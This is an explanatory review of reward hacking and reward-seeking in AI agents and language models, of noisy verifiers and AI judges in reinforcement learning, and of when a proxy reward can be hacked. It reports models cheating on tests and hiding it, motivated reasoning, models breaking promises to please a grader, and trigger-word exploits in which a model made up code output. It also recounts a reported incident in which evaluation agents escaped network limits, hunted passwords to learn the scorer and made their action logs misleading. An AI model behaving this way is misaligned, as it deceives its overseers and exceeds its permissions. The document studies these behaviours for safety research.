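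With invented values of $d_0 = 0.8$, $d_K = 0.2$, $k = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$, an agent facing a task it can't solve honestly has these options:

| Rule | Cheat openly | Cheat and hide it | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating earns 1, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Cheating earns 1, detected cheats forfeit it | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Cheating earns nothing | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |

The penalty gives the agent a reason to hide its cheating but not to stop. On tasks the agent can solve, though, the penalty does prevent cheating if honest effort lowers the agent's payoff by less than $p\,d_K + c + k$, which is 0.35 here.

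The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, are more hopeful about penalties because a developer can set an agent's penalty as high as it likes, whereas an employer can't fine someone more than they own. In a comparison like Baum's, a penalty of 1,000 would make the rules worth following at any detection rate above 0.4%. This works only if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. If the agent can erase the evidence, the detection rate $d$ is zero and no penalty is large enough. The developer then has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from breaking the rules, for instance by giving credit for stopping.

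Baum extends the argument to *motivated reasoning*, in which a model argues its way to the conclusion that earns reward. This can happen even if the reward doesn't score the reasoning. In a language model, the reasoning is part of the text that leads to the action, so an update that strengthens a successful run also strengthens any excuse that preceded the action. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) measured this by having another model rate reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). As training rewarded behaviour that contradicted the models' written principles, their reasoning became more motivated on every task.

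### What language models have learned from reward

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) separates reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what would score highly and acting on the answer. The boat that circled for points was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Counts of reward hacking are therefore weak evidence about goals, and Turner makes the same point in reply to people who cite them against the 2022 argument.

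Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025, addresses the question more directly. Højmark and colleagues report that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, so the models had learned something broader than a trick for passing tests. But the result also depended on the instructions. *Inoculation prompting* partly prevented the wider misbehaviour by presenting the hack as acceptable in the training prompt, so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicted with what the developer asked for.

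A possible explanation is that the policy-gradient formula strengthens an action *in a state*, and for a language model the state includes the instructions. The same reward for the same hack therefore strengthens cheating against the developer's wishes if the instructions were ordinary, but strengthens following instructions if they permitted the hack. This fits Turner's account better than the idea that an agent adopts the reward function's goal, although Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can still generalise in undesirable ways.

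*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) likewise found that reward changed models less than one might fear. The experimenters trained models to have a particular character, with written rules, and then rewarded them for breaking the rules. Outside the narrow behaviour that earned reward, the models' character eroded only partly. However, they produced more motivated reasoning than an ordinary model when they learned to answer harmful requests, and monitors caught fewer of their hacks after training that rewarded hacking.

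If reward works by strengthening particular computations, developers can try to control where the changes go. Hu, Ward and colleagues, including Turner, try this in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). They use a monitor to detect hacks in training, but instead of subtracting reward, they confine the updates from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. This can remove even hacks that the monitor missed, and it avoids Baum's problem because the model never gains from fooling the monitor. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

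The most striking evidence for the other side is an incident from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August. According to Gans and Holden's summary of it, many agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but continued because the benchmark's public description led them to expect a check on how they had obtained those answers. The agents looked for passwords and keys largely to learn how the scorer worked, and some tried to make the record of their actions misleading.

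An agent that only wanted the answers would have stopped. These agents acted on a model of how they would be scored, as one would expect from Baum's analysis. But OpenAI's grader didn't perform the check, so the additional attacks could not have earned them anything. The agents were pursuing what they mistakenly believed would score well, a belief that training had presumably shaped.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models had to write code to a specification that one of the tests contradicted. Five of them cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of runs. After the experimenters added a sentence saying which had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in all but one the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. This is evidence against a fixed desire to pass tests, which one added sentence should not have changed. But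 the result is also consistent with a model that cares about its score, since such a model might have read the sentence as information about what the grader would check.

### An observation that would separate the two views

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, an agent that pursues the score and an agent that pursues the task behave identically. Telling them apart requires a situation in which the score and the task conflict and the agent believes they do. Stating the conflict in a prompt doesn't work well, because models often recognise it as a test and choose what they think the testers want to see.

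Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the models' beliefs instead. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the first style, then

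$$R(\text{grader likes it, developer doesn't}) - R(\text{developer likes it, grader doesn't})$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. The method gave the right answer on short coding tasks for models that the experimenters had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

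| Snapshot | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so a model that followed its developer would have shown the reverse pattern. Sensitivity to the grader also increased over training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though not equally in all of them. Comparisons that left out the grader changed little. In another model, explicit training in reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

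This is strong evidence that reward can become something an agent aims at, but it does not show that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The replication was a course project. The two models' training also differed in many ways, so the amount of training, the kind of task or the starting model could explain the different results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help identify the cause.

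Turner doesn't call a system a *reward optimiser* just because it is sensitive to the grader. It must reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that makes this choice more than 70% of the time across varied situations and also tries to influence the reward signal. The o3 snapshots don't meet this description, since the model was still finishing its coding task when it broke its promise. The coffee robot could be tested by letting it choose between delivering a cup with the sensor switched off and pressing the sensor with the cup still in its gripper. Reward would be its goal if it pressed the sensor in new buildings without ever having earned reward for a press, whereas continuing to deliver would show that it had learned to care about something in the delivery.

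## Whether random errors in reward average out

The views described so far lead to different ways of handling rewards that vary for no visible reason. A designer who maximises average reward can ignore random scoring errors if training averages them out, but one who suspects missing information, or who thinks training strengthens whatever earns reward, will first want to know what the errors depend on.

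### What Q-learning guarantees

The oldest evidence favours averaging. *Q-learning* is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking each action in each state and acting well afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new sample:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The sample in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the old estimate the sample replaces.

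In 1992, Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the conditions in modern notation:

- There are finitely many states and actions, future rewards are discounted, and no reward exceeds some fixed size.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

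Tsitsiklis notes that the rewards may be random as long as they are bounded. Trying every action in every state infinitely often is a demanding requirement, but Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes are random.

The condition on learning rates requires them to shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Suppose the coffee robot's run ends after each handover, so that only the immediate reward matters. Learning rates of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on meet the condition and make the estimate a plain average of all rewards so far, which approaches 7. Rates of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrink too fast, so the robot's initial guess keeps 29% of its weight forever. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimate never settles and typically misses 7 by about 2.

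The estimates converge to the average reward the agent receives, which may differ from the average the designer intended. The robot's faulty sensor records 0 for 20% of successful handovers, so the robot learns a value of 5.2 instead of 7. Suppose it could also leave the cup on a shelf for a guaranteed reward of 6. Handing over the cup is better, but with enough practice the robot will learn to use the shelf. Errors that average zero for every action do no lasting harm. The sensor's errors are also random, but each one lowers the reward for a handover.

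### Why the best-looking action looks too good

Real training uses finite data, which biases Q-learning even if every reward is correct on average. The update uses the highest of several estimates, which is often too high because of luck. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average. With two actions the excess is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. Halving the excess takes four times as much data.

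*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large this bias can get in a roulette experiment. The agent could place one of 170 one-dollar bets or leave the table, which earned nothing. Nearly every bet loses about five cents on average, so leaving is best. Q-learning still valued the bets at more than $20 each after 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action.

The errors accumulate because every bet leads back to the same table, so the highest estimate feeds into the update for all the others. With a discount of 0.95, if the highest estimate were always just $1 above the average, the average would settle where $v = -0.05 + 0.95(v+1)$, at about $18. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which puts no useful limit on how long convergence takes.

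Van Hasselt's solution, *double Q-learning*, keeps two sets of estimates and updates each from different experience. It uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. If an action looks good in the first set by luck, that luck doesn't affect its estimate in the second, so with ten equally good actions the average error is zero.

When the actions differ in value, this method can underestimate. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The higher of two single estimates averages 1.20, which is too high. With double estimates, the first set picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the average is 0.76, which is too low. van Hasselt shows that double Q-learning still converges to the optimal policy. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), which adapts it to deep neural networks, describes overestimation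 as still pervasive. Any error in the estimates can cause overestimation, even when rewards aren't random.

### Learning from a verifier that makes mistakes

Many language models now learn by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps no estimates of value. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's *advantage*:

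$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a question has the most influence when half its answers pass and none when all its answers get the same reward.

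A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Wrong answers then earn 0.1 on average and right answers earn 0.8, so the gap is 0.7. In general, the gap is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

where FPR and FNR are the rates of false positives and false negatives. Statisticians call this *Youden's index*. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.7 \times$ the correct reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.1, so the errors shrink the signal without changing its direction.

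Error rates vary widely among real verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives $J \approx 0.90$. A language model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives $J \approx 0.50$. Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2".

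In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how such errors affect training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards. Subtracting the average advantage of wrong answers from that of right ones cancels the group's mean and leaves $J/\sigma$.

A policy-gradient update changes the score for wrong answers in proportion to this gap times $p(1-p)$, the same factor as when the coffee robot learned to press its sensor. Converting the score back into a probability multiplies the change by $p(1-p)$ again. With $\eta$ for the step size, the result is

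$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If $J$ is zero, the model only drifts. If $J$ is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, and the wrong answers replace the right ones. At the error rates above, a model that is right half the time learns at about 70% of its normal speed.

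The delay grows towards the end of training. The share of wrong answers, $p$, eventually falls as $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier, but only as $1/t$ if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers. Counting from the start of training, getting wrong answers down to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as getting them down to 1% with the imperfect verifier, and about three times as long with a perfect one. If the model never gets a question right, $p$ stays at 1 whatever the verifier does.

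Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while flipping rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But noise also lowered the final score the model reached in the available training time. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 without noise, while at $J = 0.3$ it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

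The formula offers a possible reason for the difference between the two kinds of error. When most answers are wrong, wrongly accepting them adds more noise than wrongly rejecting the few right ones. Suppose a model is wrong 85% of the time. With rates of 60% false positives and 10% false negatives, $\sigma$ is 0.48 and the gap in advantage is 0.63. Swapping the two rates leaves $J$ at 0.3 but reduces $\sigma$ to 0.35 and raises the gap to 0.85.

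### How much noise training tolerates

Some models can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. $J$ is only 0.2 at a flip rate of 40%. The model learned nothing at a flip rate of 50%, where $J$ is zero.

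A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. But the theory assumes very small updates averaged over all possible samples, while real training makes large updates based on a few samples. A model that is worse at the task may collapse after a run of bad updates, though this experiment doesn't establish the cause.

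Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how the pattern of random errors affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, inverting the test results sometimes for a whole group of answers and sometimes for individual answers. When they inverted whole groups, scores late in training stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, and the interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

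Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, this leaves 60% of the normal signal, pointing in the right direction.

Inverting the results of individual answers did more damage than inverting those of whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual errors (from only two runs), 0.891 with group errors and 0.900 without noise. If the model gets a question wrong eight times out of eight, inverting the whole group turns eight zeros into eight ones, and the model still learns nothing from it. But if each result has a 10% chance of being inverted, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer earns a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is 2.65, larger than that of a right answer in a group where two pass.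 These updates cancel out over many questions, but each one moves the model in a random direction.

Random errors can also permanently lower accuracy when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, as it often does. For a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the usual measure of distance between policies, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the odds start at even and $\beta = 0.25$, the best policy is right 98% of the time with a perfect verifier ($J = 1$). At $J = 0.4$ it is right only 83% of the time, however long training continues, because the reward gap is smaller and the penalty outweighs the gain from moving further sooner.

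This may explain some of the less favourable results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and task. Training used such a penalty, stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, and left out *clipping*, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the drop came from the training setup.

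### Gains from rewards that contain no information

Some experiments seem to show that models can learn even when $J$ is zero. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models made large gains on MATH-500 with purely random rewards. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, attributes these gains to a bias from clipping.

Suppose clipping lets one update raise a token's probability by at most 20%. A token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a token with probability 0.9 can't reach its limit, because 20% more would exceed 1. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits the upward pushes only on the rarer token. Over time, the model does more of what it already tended to do, which raises its score if its usual approach is a good one. The gain would come from the training algorithm, and a model with a worse approach shouldn't be expected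 to improve in the same way.

Other researchers dispute how far such results go. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reply by Zhu and Kang, who found that training collapsed when they replaced the correct answers with random ones. Training against wrong answers from another language model still produced gains, but smaller ones. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in their data were right, so data that looks like noise may contain some signal. Their test with random answers also differs from a random reward, because a random answer key rewards hardly any answers, while a coin flip rewards half of them.

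Studies of noisy rewards should therefore include a run with random rewards as a control. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 0.65 points, within the margin of error, while training with the correct answers raised it by about 4.7. Lv and colleagues' results include a similar check. Their model learned nothing when half the rewards were wrong, so its 72.02% when 40% were flipped came from the remaining signal in the rewards.

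### Errors that a model can learn to produce

The errors discussed so far depended only on whether an answer was right. Egashira and colleagues compared these random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on the question or on something in the answer. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy.

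| Planted error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levelled off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

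With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. (The percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's summary.)

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. A model can't avoid the errors this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

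False positives have the opposite effect, because the model earns more reward by producing more of them. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and 5% of its answers contain a word that makes the verifier accept anything. Only 5% of wrong answers pass and no right answer fails, so $J$ is 0.95 and the verifier looks excellent. But answers with the word always earn 1, while the rest earn 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, $J$ is zero, and the model has nothing more to learn from because every answer earns the same reward. Rad and colleagues' equation gives the direction of learning at any one moment, but the initial error rates aren't enough to predict the outcome if training changes them.

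This explains why accuracy levels off but not why it collapses. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum much as before. The model rewarded for "python" earned perfect reward but unlearned the arithmetic. It began to write code instead of calculating, and it made up the code's output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger:

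$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^* \mid \text{the answer contains } t\big]$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage an answer would have with a correct verifier. If $C(t)$ is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. The experiments on OLMo used many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when $C(t)$ was negative and made accuracy level off when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive $C(t)$ spread along with the right answers and also held accuracy down. Rare phrases with a negative $C(t)$ did no damage, because the ordinary reward made them rarer before the model produced them often enough to benefit.

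In another test, reducing the error rate made the result worse. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the model trained with it ended up performing worse, probably because the verifier pushed its answers consistently in one direction, either too high or too low.

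Using a correct verifier every ten steps was mostly enough to keep accuracy from levelling off, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. The model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These errors were planted in a simple task, so they show what can happen but not how often. Zhang studied errors that already existed in a widely used set of Python problems, where each problem has about three tests and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 problems. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred tests per problem.

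The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two copies performed almost identically on new problems. The copy trained on the stronger tests was ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives and found that about 48% were programs with real bugs, so harmless disagreements between the two sets of tests don't explain the small gap.

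These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed every time. But the model didn't learn to produce more of them. False positives were as common in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. This is probably because each error was specific to one problem. A bug that passes three tests about sorting a list earns nothing on a problem about dates, whereas a trigger word can earn reward on any problem. An error is therefore exploitable only if the model can find it and produce it often enough. Zhang repeated the main measurements on two other models but makes no claim beyond 400 training steps and models of about this size. A more capable model might find something that many weak tests share.

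### AI judges as random scorers

Tasks such as giving medical advice have no tests or answer keys, so developers often use a language model as the judge. It typically scores each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "recommends seeing a doctor". The judge can give the same answer different scores on different runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

When a judge scores each answer once, the spread of scores in a group mixes differences between answers with the judge's own inconsistency. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on models for legal and other professional work, separate the two by scoring each answer several times:

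$$\text{variance of single scores} = \text{variance between answers} + \text{judge noise}$$

Scoring the same answer repeatedly measures the variance due to noise in the judge, and subtracting this from the total variance leaves the variance between answers. The ratio of the variance between answers to the noise variance was a useful but imperfect predictor of whether a reward would improve in training, so Chen and colleagues use it to screen out bad judges before experts check the rest. The experts are still necessary because a judge that consistently favors something irrelevant would also have a high ratio.

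*RAR^2* (2026) applies the same idea to individual criteria with a pass or fail verdict. If $q$ is the probability that an answer passes, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

Suppose one answer passes 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. The variance of their pass rates $q$ is 0.04, and the noise variance of a single verdict, $q(1-q)$, averages 0.17, so only 19% of the total variance comes from a real difference between the answers. If each answer is judged once, they get the same verdict half the time, and the worse one wins another 5% of the time. Averaging $K$ verdicts per answer divides the noise variance by $K$, so with five verdicts it falls to 0.034 and the real difference accounts for 54% of the total.

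Inconsistent criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The method asks the judge for five verdicts on each criterion and usually drops a criterion from the reward when noise could easily explain the differences between answers. This raised the average score on five test sets from 30.62 to 33.71 for a small model and from 43.85 to 47.51 for a larger one. The comparison method also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping unreliable criteria. Using seven verdicts instead of five required 40% more calls to the judge but made almost no difference.

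Developers can remove the judge's randomness by making it always choose the most probable next word. Doing so made verdicts more consistent but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%. Repeating the judgment can't average out consistent mistakes, so in that respect they are worse than random ones.

GRPO can amplify the noise in a judge's scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives every question the same weight, even when its answers hardly differ. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the judge's noise has one of 0.1, about 99% of the variance is noise. Dividing by the total standard deviation turns that noise into advantages as large as those from a reliable comparison. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's answers. *Multi-Stakeholder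 LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how a judge that has to balance several people's interests can add further noise by changing the weight it gives each person from one call to the next.

### Combining and calibrating judges

Averaging repeated scores from one judge removes only that judge's inconsistency. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared this inconsistency with the differences between three judges. A single judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 over ten runs. Between judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221, or two to four times as large. Some of the difference between judges wouldn't matter in training that compares answers within a group, because the comparison cancels a constant difference, such as one judge scoring 0.075 higher than another on average, as happened on one measure. But training with judges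 that rank the answers differently will produce different models, much as training with different human raters would.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same model with the same rubrics but five different judges. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging two judges gave 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each alone. Averaging works best when judges make independent mistakes, and they often don't. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

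Liu and colleagues did better by accounting for uncertainty in the scores. They left an answer out of the update when the two judges strongly disagreed about it. They also used the probability that each judge gave to each rating from 1 to 5 to reduce the weight of unsure judges. Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4 and another is split evenly between 1 and 5. A plain average of their expected ratings is 3.5. Liu and colleagues' method gives the unsure judge a fifth as much weight as the certain one, which raises the average to 3.83.

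The two methods together raised the HealthBench score to 0.364, but this result calls for some caution because the weighted pair included GPT-4o mini, which also graded the final answers. On a science test with a fixed answer key, the best combination scored 0.412, only slightly above the best single judge's 0.406.

Another approach is to make one judge's uncertainty accurate. A judge is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it rates 0.8 are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, adapted a language model to output such probabilities and corrected them using 1,024 labelled answers. They then used the probabilities as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B, without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small difference in probability would cause only a small update. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it was trained with the correct answers.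 During training, the judge's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same model but using ordinary next-word probabilities.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, this is true of a judge that gives every answer a probability of 0.72 when 72% of the answers are right. A judge can also lose its calibration when the questions change. On problems that the model usually failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

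A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave true-or-false verdicts with judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings weren't consistently more accurate, but they led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons. One reason may be that true-or-false verdicts often give several answers the same total score, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers whose scores are all equal.

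Most published error rates come from fixed collections of answers, but during training the answers change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If it wrongly rejected more than 17% of the stronger model's right answers, $J$ would be negative and training would favour wrong answers.

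## What hard optimisation does to an imperfect reward

A verifier can be right about almost every answer at the start of training and still teach a model the wrong thing, as the planted trigger words showed. Anyone who wants an agent to maximise the written reward therefore has to hope that a nearly correct reward is good enough. Those who treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants expect it to fail in cases the designer never considered, and hard optimisation can find those cases.

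### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take a true reward $r$, a proxy $\hat r$ and a set of policies, and write $J$ for expected return. The proxy is *hackable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi') > J_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi') < J_r(\pi)$$

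In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Suppose the coffee robot can hand over the cup, leave it on a shelf by the desk, or keep it.

| | Hand over | Leave on shelf | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three options correctly, but it is still hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that hands over the cup 55% of the time and keeps it otherwise averages 5.5 under both rewards. Switching from always using the shelf to this policy raises the proxy return from 5 to 5.5 but lowers the true return from 6 to 5.5.

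Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is trivial (it gives every policy the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that it also holds for any smaller set that contains some policy along with all small variations of it.

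The reason is that a policy's return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. In the example of the robot that serves two desks, every policy is a point in a triangle with one option at each corner, and policies with equal return lie on parallel straight lines. If the lines for the true reward and the proxy run in different directions, they cross, and from any crossing inside the triangle the robot can change its policy to raise one return and lower the other. Let $u$ and $\hat u$ be unit vectors in the directions of steepest increase for the true reward and the proxy. A small step in the direction $\hat u - u$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, each in proportion to $1 - u\cdot\hat u$, which is positive unless $u = \hat u$.

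Restricting the policies can remove the problem. If the robot has to choose one option and stick to it, only the triangle's three corners remain, and the proxy in the table is safe. The designer could even give 10 for both the handover and the shelf, which ignores the difference between them but doesn't reverse the order of any two options. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a *simplification*. For any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, unless the policies all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this exception as a correction. Along a line, a return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so every proxy is equivalent, opposed or trivial.

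This offers limited reassurance, because training adjusts a model's probabilities in small steps and so searches something close to the whole triangle. However, a hackable proxy may do no harm, since the definition requires only that a bad switch exists, not that training will make it or that the loss will be large. For example, a robot that fully maximises the proxy in the table always hands over the cup, which is also the best policy under the true reward.

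*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore sets two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. It should exclude proxies that were never related to the objective, and it should specify how low the true reward has to fall before the result counts as hacking. The paper defines hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

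### States that report false rewards

Tom Everitt and colleagues modelled a different kind of imperfection in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Each state has a true reward, but the agent sees only an observed reward, and in *corrupt* states the two differ. This might happen because the scoring program has a bug, the supervisor has been deceived or the agent has taken control of the channel that carries its reward. Ordinary noise is easier to handle than corruption, because noisy readings can still be right on average.

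Suppose the robot serves 50 desks whose true rewards range from 0 to 9, and the sensor at one of the worst desks is stuck at 10. The fault barely affects a robot that visits desks at random, since 98% of its readings are correct. But a robot that tries every desk and then stays at the one with the highest reading will settle at the desk with the stuck sensor. The better a robot is at finding high readings, the more likely it is to end up there.

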